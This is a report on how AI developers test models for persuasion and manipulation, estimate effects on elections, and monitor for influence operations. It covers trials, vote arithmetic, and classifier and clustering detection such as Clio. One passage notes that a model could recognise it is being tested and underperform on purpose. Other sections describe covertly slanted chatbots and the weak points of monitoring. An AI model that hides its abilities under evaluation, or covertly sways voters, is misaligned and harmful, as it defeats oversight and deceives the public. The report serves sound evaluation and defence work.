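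Later models also stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a largest odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported some ability to influence people in one-on-one conversations. It added that tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and that without safeguards, attackers could misuse the model on a large scale.

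Outsiders cannot check these verdicts, because Google hasn't published the odds ratio that would trigger an alert. The larger study found a ratio of 4.76, well above 3.6, for Gemini 3 Pro on finance. Among people who already leaned towards the model's choice, 49% strengthened their view after the model tried to manipulate them, compared with 17% of those who read cards. The alert threshold might be lower or higher than 4.76, and Google might not count finance at all.

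*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay about how AI companies report their tests, argues that a public summary is accountable when readers can reconstruct the steps from task to result, result to threshold, and threshold to safeguards. Google explains the task and gives some results, but readers can't reconstruct the step from those results to the threshold.

The alert threshold also depends on an assumption about the pace of progress. Google DeepMind treats the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level as a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled test will reach the critical level. It tests sooner if it detects a significant jump in capability. This is reasonable as long as the company notices the jump, but it could miss one in persuasion, because a model could become much more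 persuasive without improving at coding or mathematics, where developers measure progress constantly.

### OpenAI's earlier persuasion tests

OpenAI ran similar tests when its Preparedness Framework still covered persuasion. For GPT-4o in 2024, it compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI versions were less persuasive overall, but more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated this as just inside the "medium" level of risk, which was low enough for release.

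OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people. Audio clips from the model shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and spoken conversations with it were 65% as effective as conversations with a person. OpenAI recruited only in US states where the upcoming Senate race was not competitive, and afterwards played participants arguments for the opposite side. These precautions reduced the risk that the experiment would influence an election.

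OpenAI tested the o1 model, released later that year, on old posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The company had the model write replies and asked human raters to compare them with the replies people had originally written. A typical o1 reply scored higher than a human one roughly 80% to 90% of the time. OpenAI again rated the risk as medium, because it was concerned only about performance clearly beyond that of humans, above about 95%. It also ran MakeMeSay and a game called MakeMePay, in which one model tries to talk another into giving it money.

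These tests had weaknesses. A rater can find an argument persuasive without changing their mind, and a score near 90% leaves little room to show improvement. But the tests let outsiders track results from one model to the next. Because OpenAI no longer rates persuasion, nobody can tell from GPT-6.2's card whether that model is more persuasive than GPT-4o.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

Researchers can't ethically cause the harm they are worried about, such as talking a volunteer out of voting in a real election, so the Google DeepMind study used small sums of money and invented charities, funds and supplements. These limits could make a model look weaker than it is, because someone who wants to win an election might use threats and lies that no ethics committee would approve. They could also make it look stronger, because people give up an opinion about an imaginary supplement more easily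 than their loyalty to a party. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says Google DeepMind is still working out how to test conversations about deeply held beliefs ethically.

The conversations were also short. Some participants left after five exchanges, whereas a voter may talk every day for months to the same chatbot, which may draw on what she said before. On the other hand, the experiment did not allow participants to leave the browser window, so they could not look anything up. A real voter can check a claim, ask a friend or see an advertisement from the other party.

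Results from one subject or country may not apply to another. In the study, results on any one of the three subjects did not reliably predict results on the others, and none of the subjects was a choice between candidates. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to sign the policy petition, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine the experimental groups, so they show that responses differed between countries, but not how much the AI's advantage over the cards varied by country. A developer that tests only in Britain, as Google did for its decision on Gemini 3 Pro, knows little about how the model would affect an election in India.

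Akbulut and colleagues also tested only text conversations between one model and one person. They did not test voices, videos, messages based on someone's personal data, or posts that a model writes for somebody else to spread. A pass therefore provides almost no evidence about a model's use in a coordinated network of fake accounts, where OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is easiest to defend.

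Customers and attackers can also change a model after the test, so the developer's result may not apply to the version they use. They can connect it to a database of voters, give it a long-term memory or let several copies work together. Grok 4.20 can run as a team of agents, but xAI tested it for manipulation only as a single agent. Anyone with an open-weight model can go further and train it on thousands of successful canvassing conversations.

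A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real voters. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a testing environment, though it could not get round the restrictions there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its chapter on weapons, under the heading "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Manipulation experiments need the same check, particularly since a chat in which a stranger rates a policy from 0 to 100 is easy to recognise as a study.

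### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers can make a test more realistic by not telling people about it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, the forum whose old posts OpenAI had used. Some were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers had another model guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. They also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

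The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. They measured this by counting the symbols that forum users award to comments that change their minds. The moderators found out only when the researchers told them after the experiment, and they complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

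The case for the experiment is that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, and that hostile groups can run the same operation without telling anyone. The researchers also checked each comment before posting it. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, but from other people, and the forum prohibits undisclosed AI comments. The users had no chance to refuse to take part, and some replied sincerely to invented accounts of abuse. Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

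The study used invented identities and hid its organiser, so its method closely resembled an influence operation. A developer that tested a model this way during an election campaign could change real votes. The result would also be less useful than it seems, because people who visit a forum to have their views challenged are not typical voters.

A developer could get some of the same realism in better ways. For example, it could pay volunteers to spend a month on a mock social network after telling them that some of the accounts will be AI, but not which ones or what they will argue for. This would allow longer contact and several fake accounts at once. Participants would be more suspicious than ordinary users, which would probably reduce the effect, but they would have agreed to take part and could leave at any time.

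### Comparing models and detecting a jump

Many of these flaws matter less when a developer compares two models than when it tries to predict what one model would do in an election. Short conversations and invented charities distort the results for both models, so a clear difference between them is still informative. If one model flips 46% of its opponents and the next flips 65% with the same cards, policies and kind of participants, the developer has good reason to investigate before release. But the distortions don't cancel out completely. For example, a new model that flips more opponents only in long conversations would look no different in a test with five exchanges.

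The test also has to be large enough. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on 400 volunteers each, half of whom start out opposed to the model's side. If the old model persuades 45% of its opposed volunteers to switch sides, the new one would have to persuade about 59% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50%, the developer would need roughly 3,100 volunteers per model. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants in total, including the control group. It could have detected a large increase but could easily have missed a moderate one, so "no significant difference" from Gemini 2.5 Pro is only limited reassurance.

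Companies' results could be compared if they used the same test. Grok's 8% in a word game can't be compared with Gemini's odds ratio of 3.6. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its experiments, so another developer or the EU's AI Office could repeat the experiments on other models. The AI Office would be a better choice, because developers have an interest in picking weak instructions or a strong control group to make their models look less manipulative.

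A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model changes many minds in a short conversation with volunteers who know they are in a study, the developer can't dismiss the risk merely because the setting was artificial. The developer can then repeat the test with the model's safeguards switched on, to see whether it refuses the hidden instructions or still follows them in more polite language, and use the transcripts to decide what to monitor after release.

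## Estimating the effect on an election from a change in opinion

A test before release can show that a model changes the minds of, say, ten more volunteers in every hundred than a leaflet does, but the number of votes the model would change also depends on how many voters would talk to it, how long they would stay persuaded and whether they would vote. Political scientists have measured some of these factors, and a developer or regulator can combine them into a rough estimate.

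### Two large trials from 2025

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a typical conversation moved opinion about 9 points towards the model's side, and about 15 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

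Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Their chatbots had much larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, moving opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

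Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that the least politically informed people were the easiest to persuade. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by 2024, but few had thought much about psychedelics. A referendum on an unfamiliar subject is therefore probably more vulnerable to persuasion by chatbots than a presidential race.

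All these people had agreed to take part in a study, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The trials therefore measure what happens once a voter is in a conversation about politics.

### Facts, training and personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychologically sophisticated strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

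An automated check, which human fact-checkers helped to validate, rated 81% of 466,769 claims in the British trial as accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information to persuade people, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opponents by an estimated 26.5 points, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

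False claims don't seem to explain why the models are persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. According to Waldron, David Rand, a senior author of both trials, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. An estimate of changed votes includes voters persuaded by accurate facts as well as those who were misled.

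Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the initial stage. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and always sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, at least level with that of the older GPT-4o. A consultancy therefore wouldn't need a leading company's best model.

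Personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive. Giving a model information about the participant's views, age or party added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Neither result rules out a larger effect from a chatbot that can draw on months of someone's private conversations.

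### Newer models and expert opponents

Whether chatbots add to the risk depends on what campaigns can already do without them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with videos of human advocates and found them about equally persuasive. For example, both the chatbot and the video raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI, so the EU's requirement to disclose that a chatbot is an AI might not reduce its influence much.

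*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots from four companies raised support on the same tuition question by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of up to a minute. The study also casts some doubt on the importance of facts, because an instruction to use more information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

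In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

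That limit matters for fake accounts. An account posing as a neighbour is obviously a machine if it replies within a second with 300 words of statistics, so to pass as human it has to write short messages and wait before sending them. It might then be only about as persuasive as a very good debater.

### From a conversation to a vote

To estimate how many votes a campaign changes, multiply the number of people it targets by the share who engage, the share of those who change their preferred candidate, and the share of changes that last until polling day. The numbers here are illustrative:

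| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | | 1,000,000 |
| People who engage in a conversation | 10% | 100,000 |
| People who change their preferred candidate | 3 in 100 | 3,000 |
| Changes that last until polling day | Half | 1,500 |
| Effect on the margin | Every switch is from the main opponent | 3,000 |

As in the consultancy scenario, each voter who switches from the main opponent changes the margin by two votes. If the 1,500 voters had instead planned to stay at home or vote for a minor party, the margin would change by only 1,500 votes.

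The 3 in 100 is the number most likely to mislead, because researchers often report an average shift on a scale, and a 3-point shift doesn't mean that three voters in 100 switch. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will probably still vote against them, while someone who moves from 49 to 52 might change sides. In Lin's trial, the two measures happened to be similar. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one respondent in 25 changed their voting intention in the United States, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. A small average shift could lead more people to change sides on an issue where many are close to the midpoint.

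The table also assumes that everyone votes and that the other side wins nobody back. If only 60% of the 1,500 people persuaded vote, the chatbot changes 900 votes. If the other side wins back a third of those, 600 remain, and the margin changes by 1,200. The people easiest to persuade are often those who follow politics least, and they tend to vote less, so turnout may reduce the effect by more than the national average suggests.

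Counter-campaigning could remove more of the effect than that. A rival party can use the same models, and if it reaches as many voters with equally persuasive conversations, the two campaigns roughly cancel out. A covert campaign in private messages would be harder for rivals to cancel out. Election authorities can also warn people in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people against such persuasion.

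### When reach matters more than ability

Doubling the share of people who engage has the same effect on the result as doubling the share who change their minds, but the two shares could plausibly change by different amounts. The next table starts from a 3,000-vote change in the margin and varies one number at a time.

| What changes | Low case | Change in margin | High case | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
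| Share who engage (10%) | 0.9%, the response to an advertisement that offered $1 for a chat | 270 | 50%, if voters already use the chatbot | 15,000 |
| Share who change their preference (3 in 100) | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 in 100, roughly as in Canada and Poland | 10,000 |
| Share of changes that last (half) | One third, as in the US trial | 2,000 | All, if the chat takes place just before voting | 6,000 |
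| Turnout (100%) | 60% | 1,800 | 100% | 3,000 |

The campaign changes the margin by 36 votes if every number is at its low value and by 100,000 if every number is at its high value. An estimate like this is useful for finding out which assumption matters most, but treating it as a forecast would be a mistake.

The 0.9% comes from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company. Their advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. When so few people engage, a better model makes little difference. Ten times as much computing power might raise a model's effect from about 9 points to nearly 11, which would change 17% more votes. A campaign could gain as much by getting ten or eleven people in every 1,000 to reply instead of nine. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters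 More Than Persuasiveness* likewise argues that the effect of digital propaganda depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is.

The consultancy's plan to swing an election with 500 fake accounts assumed that one in five of its 1.2 million contacts would keep talking. At the same 0.9% rate, only 10,800 would, and about 5,400 of those would support the leading party. The plan needed just over 6,000 of that party's supporters to switch, so it would fail even if the model persuaded all 5,400. If one in five contacts did keep talking, the model would have to switch one supporter in ten, which the chatbots in Canada and Poland came close to doing in 2025. The plan therefore depends mostly on how many strangers reply. A friendly private message might get more replies than an advertisement, but a developer can't find out how many by testing the model on paid volunteers.

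A model's ability to persuade matters more when its reach is already fixed. If a minister consults the same chatbot every morning, the only unknown is how strongly it can influence them. A more capable model might also increase a campaign's reach, for example by making fake accounts convincing enough to avoid removal. An ordinary persuasion test would not measure that increase.

### The cost of a vote

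Campaigns have limited money, so they have to weigh chatbots against advertisements and canvassers. Chen and colleagues paid between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation, depending on how they recruited people. Assuming a lasting effect of 5 votes per 100 conversations, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that outside the study, the advertisement keeps only 1% of its measured effect while the chatbot keeps all of it. The researchers reduced the advertisement's effect because people pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid study. They surveyed 12 experts about the size of this reduction and used the lowest answer, 1%, although the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%,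 its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per vote. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, the advertisement is cheaper than every version of it as long as the advertisement keeps more than about 2% of its own.

The researchers had a reason to choose a low number, and they acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. But the study doesn't establish that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes. It is more informative about scale. At the response rate they observed, an advertisement that reached 130 million Americans would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, even if the chatbot had its full effect.

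The low number for advertisements fits an older finding about campaigns in general. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 40 field experiments, added nine of their own, and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. The chatbots in Lin's US trial were roughly four times as persuasive as advertisements in earlier experiments, but those advertisements had almost no effect, so the chatbots' effect was still very small.

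There are exceptions to that average. Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to trade unions, ran experiments early in a campaign to find which voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman. AI could make such experiments cheaper by letting a campaign try many arguments on thousands of people before deciding whom to contact. Choosing the right voters might therefore help a campaign much more than tailoring the message to each voter.

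### Whether everyday chatbot use removes the problem of reach

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A developer or operator that slanted its own chatbot could reach its users without buying advertisements or waiting for strangers to reply, so the low engagement rate might no longer matter.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion with a chatbot they had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. 3,160 registered voters from three US states used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly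 persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

The researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The secret persuasion did have a small, statistically significant effect on a broader measure of opinion.

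The chatbot still failed to reach many participants because their conversations rarely gave it a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the participants it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of those participants never saw an argument. This happened even though they had all been paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers had picked basic income because it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs or money. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

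Low exposure was only part of the explanation. Even people who received the arguments moved an estimated fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The secret arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Participants likely to give the chatbot many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those likely to give it few, but were no more persuaded.

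The slant also had a commercial drawback, since people who used the slanted version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the study, though, so a company that cared more about one election than about its reputation might slant its chatbot anyway.

A slanted chatbot could decide a close election with an effect too small for the best field experiment so far to confirm. If a developer slanted a chatbot that 50 million voters used, a 1-point effect would change 500,000 votes. Velez and colleagues, who ran that experiment, expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer, but even a 0.1-point effect would change 50,000 votes. Their experiment can't show whether effects this small are real, since its margin of error ran from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the right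 one. Researchers would need more than ten times as many participants to detect a 1-point effect reliably.

AI can also influence voters who bring up politics themselves in everyday use. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users asked for a voting recommendation in about one in 10,000 conversations in late September.

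People rarely ask a chatbot how to vote, but the number who do is not negligible. Suppose 50 million voters each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot in the last four weeks of a campaign. If one in 10,000 of those 2 billion conversations included a question about how to vote, there would be 200,000 such conversations. If the chatbot steered one in ten of them towards its preferred candidate, it would change 20,000 votes without having to raise the subject itself. People who ask how to vote may be unusually interested in politics and hard to persuade, or they may ask because they haven't decided. The estimate depends heavily on which is true, and a trial that assigns people to conversations doesn't show this.

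Everyday chatbot use therefore makes voters easier to reach but doesn't get their attention, and it helps only someone who controls a popular chatbot. Testing how persuasive the model is wouldn't expose a company that used its chatbot to influence voters, because the model needn't be unusually persuasive. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and look for a political change in its answers.

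### Turnout and distrust

A campaign can also change a result by getting its supporters to vote or by discouraging its opponents' supporters from voting. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied actions as well as opinions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. In the first experiment, those who had talked to a model about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

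The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts was effective at changing opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it increased signing the least. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mostly from existing supporters. A developer that tests only whether a model changes minds could therefore miss the model's ability to mobilise people who already agree. The Google DeepMind study found a smaller effect on petition signing, but its control group read one-sided cards instead of having a neutral chat.

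Signing a petition a few minutes after a conversation is much easier than going to a polling station the following week, so the 19.7 points can't be used as an estimate of the effect on turnout. Suppose a campaign talks to 100,000 of its supporters and gets one more in every 100 to vote. That would add 1,000 votes to its margin, a third of the effect in the original example. Each extra voter adds only one vote to the margin, but the campaign could hold these conversations on polling day, so the effect would have little time to fade.

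A supporter of the leading party who stays at home reduces its margin by one vote, while one who switches to the other side reduces it by two. The consultancy that needed just over 6,000 voters to switch would therefore need just over 12,000 of the leading party's supporters to stay at home. That might still be easier, because a discouraged voter doesn't have to start liking the other side. Ethical limits on experiments would make the effect of discouraging voters hard to measure in advance.

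This calculation can't account for distrust in the election. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and the belief that a count was rigged, when it wasn't, is one of that kind. If 1,500 people came to believe this, the vote totals might not change, but some of those people could harass election workers or refuse to accept the winner. The harm would depend on who they were and what their leaders told them to do, and the number of changed minds doesn't measure either.

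An influence operation can also cause distrust without persuading anyone, if people hear that it "targeted a million voters" and assume that it decided the election. In the first example, a campaign of that size changed 1,500 votes, and with the engagement rate from the Meta advertisement, it would have changed 135. Investigators who expose an operation should therefore publish an estimate of how many people engaged with it, as well as how many it tried to reach.

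## Monitoring for influence operations after release

A test with paid volunteers can't show how many strangers will answer a campaign's messages, or whether a platform will remove the campaign's accounts before they do. After release, a developer can observe real campaigns by monitoring how customers use its model, and may stop one before polling day. But it has to find them among millions of legitimate customers, which makes the work slower and harder to automate.

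### From a signal to a ban

Suppose a foreign government pays a consultancy to defeat the leading party in a national election. The consultancy's staff use 50 accounts with the developer of a commercial language model to write text for 500 fake social media profiles.

The developer begins by collecting signals. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, reports from employees, feedback from users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its own service. Most signals also have innocent explanations, so one is rarely enough:

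| Signal | What it can show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content of requests | Invented identities, or one political message in many local voices | A novelist, a teacher, a party's own press office |
| Account behaviour | Heavy or automated use; several accounts doing the same job | A marketing or translation business |
| Payment data | One customer paying for accounts that appear separate | A university or company that pays for its staff |
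| Network data | Accounts that connect from the same place | People who share an office or a mobile network |
| Outside tips | Where the material appeared and who saw it | A mistake, or a rival who wants an honest campaign banned |

Software then flags suspicious accounts. It might use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to score how closely each conversation resembles known propaganda work, and flag accounts with high enough scores. A single request for a post complaining about hospital waiting times in the voice of a retired nurse is weak evidence of an influence operation, but fifty requests for the same complaint in fifty local voices are much more suspicious.

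Next, the developer groups accounts that seem to be linked, for example because one customer pays for them or because they reuse the same instructions. This step matters more for influence operations than for many other kinds of misuse, because an influence operation consists of coordination and concealment, which may not be visible in any one account. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen, by contrast, may reveal the danger in a single conversation.

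Human investigators then read some of the group's conversations and try to work out who the customer is and who the text is for. A party's press office also asks for many versions of one message, and its requests may look almost identical to the consultancy's. But the consultancy hides its client and invents its speakers, so the investigators need evidence about both, which a classifier that sees only the requests may not have.

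The conversations show what the consultancy asked for, but not what it published. Investigators therefore search social media and websites for the same text. If they find it, they can see which profiles posted it and how many people responded, which gives the developer some evidence of its reach. If they don't find it, they know only that someone generated a lot of political posts.

The developer bans the accounts if it has enough evidence. If it is less sure, it can limit what they do while it continues to investigate. Deciding when to ban them is harder close to an election. An early ban stops the accounts from generating more text, but watching them for a few more days might reveal the rest of the network.

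A ban also leaves the 500 fake profiles online, and the consultancy can keep posting from them. Only the social media platform can remove them, so the developer needs to give it the profile names and matching posts. The developer may also inform election authorities or the police. This can be awkward when the government is contesting the election, because officials who answer to the ruling party would learn about a campaign against it, or perhaps one that supports it.

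Finally, the developer uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards. It can train the classifier on the new examples, teach the model to refuse similar requests, and revise its tests. OpenAI commits to finding the root cause, scope and impact of an incident and to fixing the underlying problem, with a retrospective "if needed". Monitoring can also make the tests more accurate. For example, the threshold in the consultancy scenario depended on a guess that one in five strangers would keep talking, and an investigation of a real campaign could replace that guess with a measured reply rate.

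### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to influence operations. Its classifier flags 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In an influence operation | 1,000 | 990 |
| Not in one | 99,999,000 | 99,999 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,989 |

Just under 1% of the flags are correct because of the base-rate problem. When the target is very rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false positives than correct flags.

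If the developer automatically banned every flagged account, it would shut out about 100,000 innocent people. Many would probably be people who write about politics for a living or as volunteers, since their requests look most like propaganda work. Banning them in the last weeks of a campaign would itself interfere with the election. Human review would avoid that, but at half an hour per account it would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 people.

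A more sensitive classifier would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only ten correct flags. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 for half of the flags to be right.

Grouping linked accounts is a cheaper way to improve the odds that an investigation finds a real operation. Suppose the 1,000 accounts belong to 20 operations of 50 accounts each, and the developer can sort all its other accounts into 2 million linked groups of 50. It investigates a group only if the classifier has flagged at least four of its members. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent group has about a one in 4.5 million chance of meeting that threshold, so the developer should expect less than one false group alongside the 20 real ones.

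Grouping also makes up for a weak classifier. If the classifier caught only 20% of the accounts in operations, an operation with 50 accounts would produce about ten flags, and the four-flag rule would detect it more than 99% of the time. The developer could therefore set a much higher threshold for flagging individual accounts and still find most operations of this size.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that false alarms are random. A classifier that wrongly flags one person in a campaign office will probably flag their colleagues too, because they do similar work. Suppose 1,000 campaign offices, newsrooms and research groups trigger the rule for this reason. Only about 2% of the flagged groups would then be influence operations, but reviewers would have 1,020 groups to check instead of 100,989 accounts. Five reviewers, each checking one group a day, could finish within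 a year.

A lead from outside also improves the odds, by telling investigators where to look. Imagine that a social media platform finds some of the consultancy's fake profiles and sends their posts to the developer. The developer searches for requests that could have produced those posts and narrows the field to 2,000 accounts, including all 50 of the consultancy's. The same classifier would now flag 49 or 50 of those and about two others, so roughly 96% of its flags would be right. The improvement comes from the smaller pool, in which one account in 40 belongs to the consultancy, compared with one in 100,000 before.

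These figures are illustrative, and a developer would struggle to replace them with real ones. It can estimate its false-alarm rate by checking a sample of flags, but to know its detection rate, it would have to know how many operations it had missed. The calculation still shows why a claim such as "our classifier is 99% accurate" is weak evidence of how well a developer monitors for influence operations. How the developer links accounts and who gives it information may matter more than the classifier's accuracy.

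### Reading conversations or analysing patterns

Investigators learn most by reading what a customer wrote, but people discuss their politics, health and families with chatbots, and EU data protection law gives political opinions special protection. A developer that read every political conversation to protect an election would be surveilling voters. There are also far too many conversations for people to read.

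Analysts can instead look for patterns across many conversations without reading any of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description. The system then arranges thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad headings. Analysts can browse these headings and sort the clusters by features such as language or conversation length.

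As further privacy protection, Anthropic designed Clio to discard any cluster that contains too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining descriptions that contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the final clusters. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

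Clustering conversations with Clio suits the detection of coordinated misuse because a pattern can be obvious across accounts even when each conversation looks harmless. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned it. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for unexpected problems before major world events, and its staff have reviewed election-related clusters. Anthropic does not act automatically against accounts on the basis of a cluster alone. This is sensible because a cluster of people who write political posts will include many honest campaigners.

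Clio loses some information to protect privacy. If only three accounts make an unusual kind of request, analysts won't see a cluster for it, whether the accounts belong to propagandists or to patients with a rare disease. A cluster about local election posts also doesn't show which users are pretending to be someone else. The published results leave out business customers and anyone who connects their own software to Claude, and a consultancy might well belong to one of those groups. Anthropic says it excluded them because it wanted to study individual use, so the exclusion doesn't mean that it fails to monitor business accounts.

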